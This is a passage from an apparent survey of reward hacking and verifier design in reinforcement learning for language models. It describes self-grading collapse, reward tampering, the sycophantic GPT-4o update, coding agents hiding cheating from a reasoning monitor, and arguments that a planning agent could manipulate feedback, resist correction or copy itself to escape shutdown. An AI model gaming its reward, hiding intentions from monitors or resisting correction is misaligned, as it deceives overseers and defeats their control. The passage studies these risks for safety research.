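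The method also worked without a stronger model to write and apply the criteria. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 with the GPT models in those roles and 58.3 with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from.

### The gains and costs of changing the criteria

Updating rubrics during training is useful mainly because it can respond to faults nobody foresaw. Shao and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with one request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The initial rubric had a single criterion, that the response should mention the first paper on the technique. During training, some responses unexpectedly contained Python code, which the fixed rubric did nothing to discourage. When rubrics could evolve, GPT-4.1 wrote negative criteria about irrelevant code, and such responses became less common. Because the initial rubric was deliberately thin, the experiment shows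 that updating can work but not how often a good initial rubric would need it.

The faults a rubric-writing model can find depend on which responses it compares. DR Tulu's rubric writer looks for differences within a group of current reports, so it may miss an exploit that all of them share. OnlineRubrics could catch such an exploit by comparing current responses with the original policy's, which probably lack it. Comparing them with responses from the previous step's policy is less likely to help, because that policy has probably learned the same exploit.

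DR Tulu's pruning creates a related risk. Once a negative criterion has removed a fault from every report in a group, scores on that criterion no longer vary and the system drops it. If the fault returns, the rubric writer has to detect it again.

Updating also makes scores hard to compare over time. In the burn example, answer A scored 7/10. If the rubric gains a criterion with a weight of 4 that A doesn't meet, the same answer scores 7/14, or 0.5. The reward can therefore fall because the rubric has become stricter, even if the policy hasn't got worse. The training algorithm still works because it scores each group of answers with the same rubric and keeps no running estimate from earlier steps. But developers need a separate, fixed test to track progress. For this, Rezaei and colleagues used new prompts with only human-written criteria.

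Another drawback is that no expert reviews the added criteria. General prompts in the OnlineRubrics experiment had about ten human-written criteria each, so eight new ones would make up over 40% of the list. In one published example, the prompt is for a way to synthesise a chemical, but the criteria listed for one version of the method concern the protection of human neurons. The mistake may be in the figure and not in the training run, but the procedure has no human check that would catch such a criterion.

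New criteria also don't correct the judge's mistakes and may cause more of them. In the same example, one added criterion requires a plausible synthesis, a justification for each step and a distinction between established and speculative reactions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give full credit when a response meets only part of such a combined criterion. Splitting this one into three would make each judgement simpler, but the merging step in OnlineRubrics tends to combine criteria instead.

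## Training the verifier with the policy

Updating a rubric changes the criteria but not the judge that applies them. Researchers can also train the judge, or *verifier*, alongside the policy. The verifiers in these experiments are neural networks, mostly language models, so they can get better or worse during the run.

### Why a fixed verifier falls behind

As a policy improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. A verifier that catches an arithmetic slip may miss a proof that assumes its own conclusion. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that written feedback that helped an early policy can also become redundant, while feedback that was once too difficult to follow becomes useful. Its method therefore alternates between training the critic and the policy.

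*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen verifier with one that kept learning. Its method, TTRL-CoCoV, trains a language model on mathematics questions without an answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, and the method usually treats the most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. With majority voting alone, reward accuracy fell to about 40% late in training.

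TTRL-CoCoV reduces this problem by having the same model check answers as well. What happens next depends on how many responses agree:

- If at least 60% agree, the majority answer trains both the policy and the verifier.
- If 40% to 60% agree, the majority answer trains only the policy.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier tests the five most common answers eight times each, by substituting them back into the problem. Among the answers that pass more than half of their tests, the most common one becomes the label. If none passes, the method skips the question.

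For example, 20 of the 64 responses might give the answer 12, and 15 might give 18. If 12 passes three of its eight tests and 18 passes six, training treats 18 as correct.

On the 2025 AIME, the policy got 18.2% of answers right when the verifier was trained with it and 9.8% when the verifier was frozen. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 47.0% with the co-trained verifier and 28.8% with the frozen one. As the policy changed, the frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35%, while the co-trained verifier's error rate fell.

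This is good evidence that a weak frozen verifier can fall behind the policy, but it doesn't show that a much stronger one would. The frozen verifier had only the ability of the untrained 4-billion-parameter base model. Another important part of TTRL-CoCoV is a bonus reward for correct solutions of unusual length, which is meant to keep the policy trying different approaches. Without this bonus, accuracy on the same test was 13.5%, even though the verifier kept learning.

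### When the same weights answer and grade

Using one model as both policy and verifier saves memory, but training can then raise the reward by changing the verifier's judgments as well as the policy's responses. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using requests such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A language model turned each request into a fixed checklist. The verifier answered yes or no to each item, and the reward depended on the share of items that passed.

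The policy was Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The gold measure was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. When the policy graded itself without safeguards, its IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, even as its training reward improved.

A small example shows how this can happen. Imagine a model that writes a good answer 40% of the time and a poor one otherwise. At first, it gives its good answers 0.9 and its poor ones 0.5, so its average reward is

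0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

| | Share of good answers | Score for a good answer | Score for a poor answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| The answers improve | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| The grading becomes lenient | 40% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| The grader always says yes | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A policy trained against a separate, fixed verifier can raise its reward only by changing its answers. If the two share weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient, and in this setting leniency raises it more. Once the verifier approves every answer, good and poor answers earn the same reward, so training no longer reinforces good answers over poor ones. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*.

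They argue that self-grading is also risky because answering and grading draw on the same learned habits, so the answers a model produces most readily may also be the ones its grader is most overconfident about. But bad grading alone probably doesn't explain the fall. When Dash and colleagues used the initial model as an external verifier, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, so it had learned nothing useful but hadn't collapsed. That run was shorter, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

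#### The remedy

The stabilised version, Soft-SVeRL, has several safeguards:

- The verifier judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random errors.
- It also trains on examples with known correct verdicts.
- It trains on the policy's recent answers too, using its own verdicts as labels when they are fairly consistent. With eight votes, six or more yes votes make a positive example and three or fewer make a negative one. The method doesn't use items with four or five yes votes as labels.
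- If an answer fails at least one item, a penalty discourages the yes votes it received. This directly opposes the drift towards leniency.

With known verdicts, three votes and a strong penalty, IFEval accuracy was 74.8%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, probably because the strong penalty also suppressed deserved yes votes. Adding the policy's recent answers brought it to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three brought it to 77.0%.

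These runs all lasted 100 steps, while the reported collapse took place over 400 steps. The runs show that the safeguards can produce a modest improvement, but not that the safeguards prevent collapse in longer training.

Larger external verifiers did much better. After 500 steps, the policy scored 84.2% with a fixed 20-billion-parameter verifier and 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training on the exact rule-based program gave 88.9%. These results are a good reason for developers who can afford a strong separate verifier to use one, even if it stays fixed during the run.

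#### Shared weights can also interfere with each other

A lenient verifier can't inflate the reward if a program supplies the reward, but generating and judging answers may still compete for the same weights. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, with unit tests as the reward. One version also learned to repair failed programs and to pick the better of two programs. For both versions, they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

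The combined training raised the pass rate on training problems from 59.3% in the first iteration to 69.6% in the sixth. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, accuracy fell from the original model's 79.6% to 77.4%. At the fifth iteration, the combined version's KL divergence from the original model was 0.0822, about 34 times that of the version trained on unit tests alone (0.0024).

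The drop on HumanEval amounts to fewer than four of its 164 problems, and each version had only one run. The extra training was also mainly code repair, with judging given only a twentieth of the weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the risk of mixing tasks in one adapter than about the effect of learning to judge.

### Rewarding the verifier for matching known answers

A verifier can train on the policy's latest outputs while a separate check determines which are correct. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for programming. One 4-billion-parameter model writes four solutions to each problem, and unit tests determine which are correct. The same model then reads solutions in pairs and scores each one from 1 to 10, which the method rescales to between 0 and 1.

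The policy's reward comes from the tests. The verifier's reward depends on how closely its scores match the test results, which count as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one:

reward for each score = 1 − |score − test result|, if the difference is at most 0.2; otherwise 0

The verifier receives the average of the two rewards. Its reward is 0.9 if it scores a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and zero if it scores both 0.5.

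The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet collapse". Without it, a score of 0.5 would always earn half the maximum reward. A verifier that couldn't tell whether a solution was right would earn no more on average by committing to an answer, so it could settle on giving every solution 0.5.

#### The empty solution loop

The other failure comes from adding the two rewards together. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.1, and the verifier earns an average of 0.6 for judging its serious attempts. With equal weights, the total is 0.7. If the policy submits empty programs instead, it earns 0, but the verifier can earn 1 for recognising that they are wrong, so the model can get a higher total reward by not attempting the problem.

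Singh and colleagues prevent this "empty solution loop" by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution. If every solution is empty, there are no valid pairs and no reward for judging them. An empty program next to a correct one is still easy to judge, so some incentive to write empty programs remains. But the policy now has to solve the problem at least once to benefit, and it loses a chance to pass the tests with every empty program it writes.

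#### What joint training added

After 150 steps, the jointly trained model solved more problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to write code, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points on CodeContests. Both models produced eight outputs per problem. The code-only model wrote eight solutions, while the joint model wrote four solutions and four judgements.

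Singh and colleagues also trained a version whose verifier learned from solutions that the original model wrote before training. When each model generated several solutions and chose one by pairwise comparison, the version whose verifier learned from current solutions did better on all three tests. This supports keeping the verifier's training data up to date, but it doesn't show that the verifier is safe to use as a reward, because the verifier never sets the policy's reward in V1.

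#### A learned reward with a rule-based anchor

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the verifier in that riskier role. It trains a separate reward model that takes the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer as input. This model scores every response, and the method updates it at every training step.

The updates rely on rule-based checkers being more reliable when they accept an answer than when they reject one. In a test of one such program, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct answers (63%). It rejected many correct answers because of their format. Cooper therefore uses an accepted response from the current policy as the good example in each pair. For the bad example, another language model alters that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the checker must reject the altered version.

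The reward model can then learn to accept formats that the checker misses, while the reference answers limit how far its scoring can drift. Average accuracy rose by only 0.54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One weakness is that the bad examples don't come from the policy, so if the policy produces a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly, that answer isn't used as a bad example in the next update.

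### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for proofs

Proofs in ordinary prose have no final answer to compare with a key, which is why DeepSeek left them out of R1's training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for them, starting from the judgement of mathematicians. The procedure has the following steps:

1. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, and a DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.
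2. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score without seeing a reference solution. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, provided that it followed the required format.
3. Mathematicians also rated the verifier's lists of faults. The team used these ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.
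4. The policy trained to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its main reward.
5. The improved policy wrote new proofs that were harder to check. The team labelled them and used them to retrain the verifier, then repeated the cycle.

Under the second step, a verifier could earn full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while citing a flaw that doesn't exist. The third step adds a check for this. With it, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier supplied both those ratings and part of the training reward, so the ratings aren't an independent measure of the improvement.

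#### A reward for admitting mistakes

The policy also has to assess its own proof. When Shao, Luo and colleagues first asked a proof-writing model to do this, it tended to claim success even when the external verifier easily found faults. They therefore used the following reward, provided that the format was right:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is 1 minus the gap between the policy's score and the verifier's, multiplied by a rating of the policy's analysis. Assuming the highest rating for every analysis, the possible rewards include:

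| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the verifier can find a flaw, the policy always earns more reward for admitting it than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it. If the verifier misses the flaw, the policy earns the full reward even if it misses the flaw too.

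#### Refreshing the verifier

Labelling new proofs by hand became slower as the errors grew subtler. The team first had the verifier produce several analyses of each proof to help the human experts, then automated the process. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the analysis several times, and a majority of the checks must confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest score it received, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the label is 1. The team sends the remaining proofs to experts or discards them.

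In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Repetition helps because a single analysis can miss a fault by chance. If each independent analysis has a 20% chance of finding the fault, all 16 miss it only 2.8% of the time (0.8¹⁶). But if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of fault, the chance is 0% however many analyses it runs. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the same fault.

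DeepSeekMath-V2 alternates between training the verifier and training the policy that writes proofs, so it is closer to retraining in rounds than to continuous joint training. In each iteration, the team trains the verifier first and then starts the policy from the verifier's weights. The next verifier starts from a model that combines proof writing and verification. During policy training, a separate verifier scores the proofs, so the policy can't raise its reward by grading its own proofs more leniently.

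The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the verifier, graded these proofs. The results also depended on a large search, in which the model started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores show that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the effect of refreshing the verifier.

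### Training against an adversary

Developers can train another model to look for weaknesses in a reward model instead of waiting for the policy to find them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find responses that fool a reward model, then adds them to its training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and produced better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that policies trained on hardened reward models drifted less from the model they started from before reinforcement learning, and a language-model judge preferred their responses to that model's. Both methods can harden the reward model before the policy's main training run.

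Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model frozen and train a second network, the "auditor", to detect responses that exploit it. A "hacker" policy first searches for such responses, and the auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. During ordinary training, the auditor then reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits. An auditor trained in one domain also helped to suppress exploits in others. This is useful because exploits spread between domains too. A hacker trained to cheat on code became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for flattery.

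The policy and verifier can also train against each other throughout training. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to produce more realistic movement. The generator could easily exploit a written formula that measured how much the brightness of each point changed as the point moved. Minimising that change directly led to blurry, static videos. They instead trained a network to distinguish real videos from generated ones by their motion, and used its output as the reward. They then alternated between updating the generator and updating this network.

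Real videos give the network a steady supply of examples with known labels, so it can't rate every video highly without failing to tell real videos from generated ones. But generated videos can differ from real ones in ways that don't make them worse. The network might learn to detect a harmless artefact of the generator, which would then be rewarded for removing the artefact without making the motion any more natural.

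*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that adversarial training can also be unstable because the reward again keeps changing during training.

### What keeps the verifier honest

The designs differ most in how they keep the verifier from drifting. They also differ in whether the verifier's verdicts affect the policy's reward, which matters because an error does more damage if the policy can get more reward by exploiting it.

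| Design | What anchors the verifier | Do its verdicts affect the policy's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Unit tests | No |
| Cooper | Reference answers and a rule-based checker | Yes |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Mathematicians' scores, later automatic labels | Yes |
| Soft-SVeRL with safeguards | Examples with known verdicts | Yes |
| SHIFT | Real videos, in a contest with the generator | Yes |
| TTRL-CoCoV | Agreement among the model's own answers | Yes, when few answers agree |
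| Self-grading without safeguards | Nothing | Yes |

Known answers are the most reliable check on the verifier, but a developer who has them may not need a learned reward at all. Human labels cover more tasks, and fresh ones can expose new exploits, as with the live comparisons in Atari games. An adversary finds weaknesses faster than random sampling, but the developer still needs another way to confirm that the responses it finds are bad.

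TTRL-CoCoV is an exception because it improved without any outside labels. Averaged over six tests, its 4-billion-parameter model got 42.5% of answers right, compared with 31.3% before training and 45.6% for a model trained with the answer key. In mathematics, agreement on an answer is evidence that it is correct, because there are many ways to be wrong and independent mistakes seldom coincide. Agreement would be much less useful for essays, which have no single answer to agree on. Even in mathematics, only about 70% of the method's labels were correct by the end of training.

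Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, make a general case for updating the verifier along with the policy, since regular updates can counter the distribution shift that degrades a fixed verifier. But they warn that the pair can settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking", in which the exploit survives but is harder to detect. They cite URPO, a method in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable verifier and training still needed human preference data.

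In an experiment on coding agents, a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only their actions. But when researchers made the first monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning while continuing to cheat.

Such an equilibrium can look like success by the training run's own measures. If the policy writes proofs with a gap that the verifier can't detect, the proofs earn full marks, the verifier's labels confirm them, and both models appear to be improving. Unlike alignment collapse, which can occur even with correct labels, this failure depends on wrong labels. Developers can detect it only with a measure that neither model helped to produce, such as the IFEval program that revealed the fall to 55.1%. Li and colleagues note in their primer on reasoning data that tracking verifier versions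 also matters more when the verifier trains alongside the policy.

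## When the system can influence its future reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. One likely cause was a reward based on users' reactions to earlier answers.

### How user ratings changed GPT-4o

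*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

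New weights could have this effect if, for example, the primary signal gave an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings gave the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Both signals score the answers as before, but training now favours flattery.

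The ratings may not be the only cause, since the update also changed the model's training data and how it used memories about each user. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user trial instead. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had used as a reward in training. More ratings of this kind wouldn't have helped, just as more labels couldn't free the Atari policies from their reward pits. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

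GPT-4o's training reinforced the kinds of answers that people rated highly, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the model planned to sway anyone. A system that plans ahead, however, could choose actions to influence the people or programs that will later set its reward.

### Learning a goal or choosing one

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability, based on all the agent's actions and observations so far. The agent's actions can therefore affect which reward function it learns.

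- A process is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function that it will learn on average.
- A process is *unriggable* if this average is the same whatever the agent does.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change.

For an uninfluenceable process, the probability of a reward function R after a given history is

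P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | history)

The agent's actions enter only through the last factor. They can help the agent learn which world it is in, but they can't change which goal is correct in that world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence to shift its estimate of the correct goal in a direction chosen in advance.

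Suppose a robot must ask one of two teachers, Ana or Ben, whether its goal should be sorting parcels or repairing clocks, and it adopts whichever goal that teacher names. Sorting parcels is easy and would earn it 10 points, while repairing clocks is hard and would earn it 2. The table shows the robot's expected reward under three assumptions about the teachers.

| What the teachers would say | If it asks Ana | If it asks Ben | Type of process |
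|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says parcels, Ben says clocks | 10 | 2 | Riggable |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 6 | 6 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, with equal chances of parcels and clocks | 6 | 6 | Uninfluenceable |

If the robot can predict that Ana will say parcels and Ben will say clocks, it picks the easier goal, parcels, by asking Ana. If each teacher instead answers by flipping a separate coin, the robot can't favour the easier goal, but its choice of teacher still determines the goal whenever the two disagree. Asking only reveals the right goal, without influencing it, if the teachers always agree.

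Now suppose that visiting Ana reduces the robot's reward by 3 points, whichever goal it pursues. In the riggable case, asking Ana still earns 10 − 3 = 7, while asking Ben earns 2. Judged by the parcel goal, however, asking Ben would be worth 10 and asking Ana 7. Judged by the clock goal, asking Ben would be worth 2 and asking Ana −1. The robot therefore asks Ana, although this is worse for both goals, because asking her gives it the easier goal.

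Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a guaranteed loss if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, its reward functions can always be relabelled so that the optimal agent accepts one.

An agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that reverses the reward but not the side. With or without the switch, there is a 50% chance that the agent will be rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by pressing the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

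### Defining the goal by what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy and defines the goal as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. If the default is to ask Ben, the robot's goal is whatever Ben would say, and asking Ana is useful only if her answer helps predict Ben's.

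They give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope during the next hour. The agent can write the note itself. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written if the agent had been switched off, it gains nothing by forging a note.

They tested this in a grid world where an agent asks its parents which career to pursue. A banker earns 10 points for reaching a pile of money, a doctor earns 1 point for reaching a stethoscope, and each move loses 0.1 points. The standard agent gives each career half weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give, which the researchers also treated as the correct goal. Both agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The researchers ran the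 algorithm 1,000 times for each setting.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by the goal it learned | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with equal chances of either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

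When the mother always says banker, the standard agent wastes four moves on asking her, because the money has its full value only after she answers. When both parents always say doctor, the agent avoids asking them, because their answer would leave it with a goal worth 1 point, while the money is worth 5 points, half its full value, until it asks. When the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the mother would have disagreed.

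These results show the effect of the incentives in a world with only 36 possible situations, but don't establish that large language models behave this way. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the agent has to predict what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow, and the designer has to define in advance what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a concern for joint training, which relies on live human corrections.

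### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering from other reward hacking. Tampering changes the process that produces the reward, whereas the agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited a loophole in its reward function without changing the function. An agent might tamper by rewriting the reward program or by influencing the feedback that trains the program, and the second is called *feedback tampering*. It might also falsify the program's inputs. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a GPS fault that makes it appear to have reached its destination.

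In their main example, an agent moves objects around a grid and should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area:

reward = d × (diamonds in the area) + r × (rocks in the area)

The intended settings are d = 1 for diamonds and r = −1 for rocks, but the reward initially favours rocks. If the agent passes a certain square, a user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip the settings itself by standing on other squares. An agent that maximises all the reward it will ever receive sets both to 1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

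One remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*, in which the agent scores each possible future with its present reward function, even if that function will have changed by then. Suppose each rock delivered now earns 1 point and the agent could raise this to 1,000. A plan to make the change and then deliver five rocks would ordinarily score 5,000, but it scores 5 under the present function, the same as delivering the rocks without the change. The agent therefore gains nothing by tampering.

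Such an agent may still resist a legitimate correction, depending on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it predicts that it would collect diamonds after being corrected, it expects the correction to leave it with fewer rocks, so it avoids the user. If it plans as though it will always follow its present reward function, it expects the same score with or without a correction. It then has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings, and after the user corrects it, it collects diamonds as intended.

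Everitt and colleagues prove that the second design removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function under two assumptions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption could fail if other agents can inspect the function, because the agent might then gain by changing the function to show them that it will cooperate.

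Even when the assumptions hold, the present reward function may still be wrong under this design. The design also gives the agent no reason to prepare for a correction, so the agent may do something irreversible that the corrected reward would penalise.

Another option is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended reward. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible, because the correction is informative, and it disregards sources that it has reason to distrust. However, the agent can't learn from experience how reliable each source is, because it never observes the intended reward directly. The designer has to specify this reliability, and a mistake could make the agent ignore a valid correction. The agent might also seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user.

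#### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how the system collects feedback. The agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, which it samples independently.

Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. A person would give work 1 point and tampering 0, but after tampering every rating reads 10. If the ratings concern the action the agent has just taken, tampering gets 10 and work gets 1. With independent questions, half of all ratings read 10 for both actions, so the averages are

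work: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

tampering: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Training therefore favours work over tampering, even though half of the ratings are false. The guarantee covers only some kinds of corruption. If tampering raised only the ratings for tampering, they would average 5 and the ratings for work would average 1, so training would favour tampering.

### When foresight helps and when it does harm

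These remedies seem to conflict with the analysis of alignment collapse. Gauthier and colleagues blamed collapse on leaving out the parameter-steering term, so their correction makes the policy account for future changes to the reward model. Current-reward-function optimisation is designed to remove the benefit of causing such changes.

Both approaches can be right, because they make different assumptions about the labels. Suppose that retraining sets the reward for each answer equal to its latest label, and that the policy can write one of three answers:

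| Answer | Reward before retraining | Label from a careful expert | Label from a person the answer can sway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong but confident | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong and flattering | 5 | 4 | 10 |

A policy that considers only immediate reward chooses the confident mistake, which currently earns 9. A policy that also considers future reward chooses the correct answer if the careful expert provides the labels, because retraining will expose the mistake. If the answer can sway the labeller, the same calculation leads that policy to flattery, because the label then measures the success of the manipulation instead of the quality of the answer.

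Removing foresight isn't a complete protection either. If the policy happens to write a flattering answer and the labeller gives it 10, the next reward model will score similar answers higher, and ordinary training will make them more common without any planning by the policy. Something like this probably happened to GPT-4o. Foresight about updates is therefore most useful when the policy can't affect the source of the labels, and current-reward-function optimisation prevents only deliberate manipulation.

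### Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a reward that changes with the user's feedback. They argue that if experts rate a plan before anyone has tried it, the system can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or the strength of a new material.

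A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so a neural network would select and combine several to suit each request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user could also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the network. If the user were exhausted, the network might give less weight to steps and more to sleep.

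Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*. The agent learns from plentiful measurements at the lower level, while a small amount of human feedback at the upper level adjusts how much those measurements count towards its reward.

Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in a reward that can adapt. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. An adaptive reward could change at the first signs of human concern, long before that point. People similarly correct each other's goals when they notice someone gaming a target. They add that real-world trials take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. They also concede that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

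The case for grounded rewards is strong where the measurement is hard to fake. For example, a student may rate a flattering lesson highly and still fail the exam. Users often rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it, so grounded feedback might have avoided part of GPT-4o's problem. The Atari experiments also support correcting rewards during training. But Silver and Sutton only sketch their proposal and report no experiments. Its upper level also relies on user satisfaction, which is close to the signal that OpenAI thinks made GPT-4o more agreeable. According to the article *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, around this vision.

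### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, and argues that this makes the proposal dangerous. A capable agent could raise the user's step count by attaching the fitness tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. It could raise an exam result by bribing the examiner. If the reward includes human feedback, it could pressure or manipulate people into giving better feedback.

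Byrnes thinks bi-level optimisation doesn't remove the problem. He describes a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which the network can combine 100 measurements in any proportions, but every combination would lead a powerful agent to do harm. Even a clever method for choosing among the combinations would then lead to a harmful one.

Silver and Sutton's best answer is that the reward doesn't have to be right at the start, because people can correct it as problems appear. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says a system that makes paperclips, but whose overall goal is human well-being, would change course as soon as the paperclips began to distress people. Silver also says the approach needs an enormous amount of research.

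Byrnes accepts that this kind of trial and error works today. But an agent that is good enough at planning would treat a coming correction as an obstacle. It could hide its intentions, or copy itself to computers where nobody can switch it off. Everitt and colleagues' rock-collecting agent, which avoids the user to keep its reward, is a simple example of the same problem.

The agent may also not pursue the reward as written. Many agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong for plans they have never tried. Experience normally corrects such errors, but if the plan is to escape or to edit the reward function, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because of what they want now, even though taking it would be rewarding.

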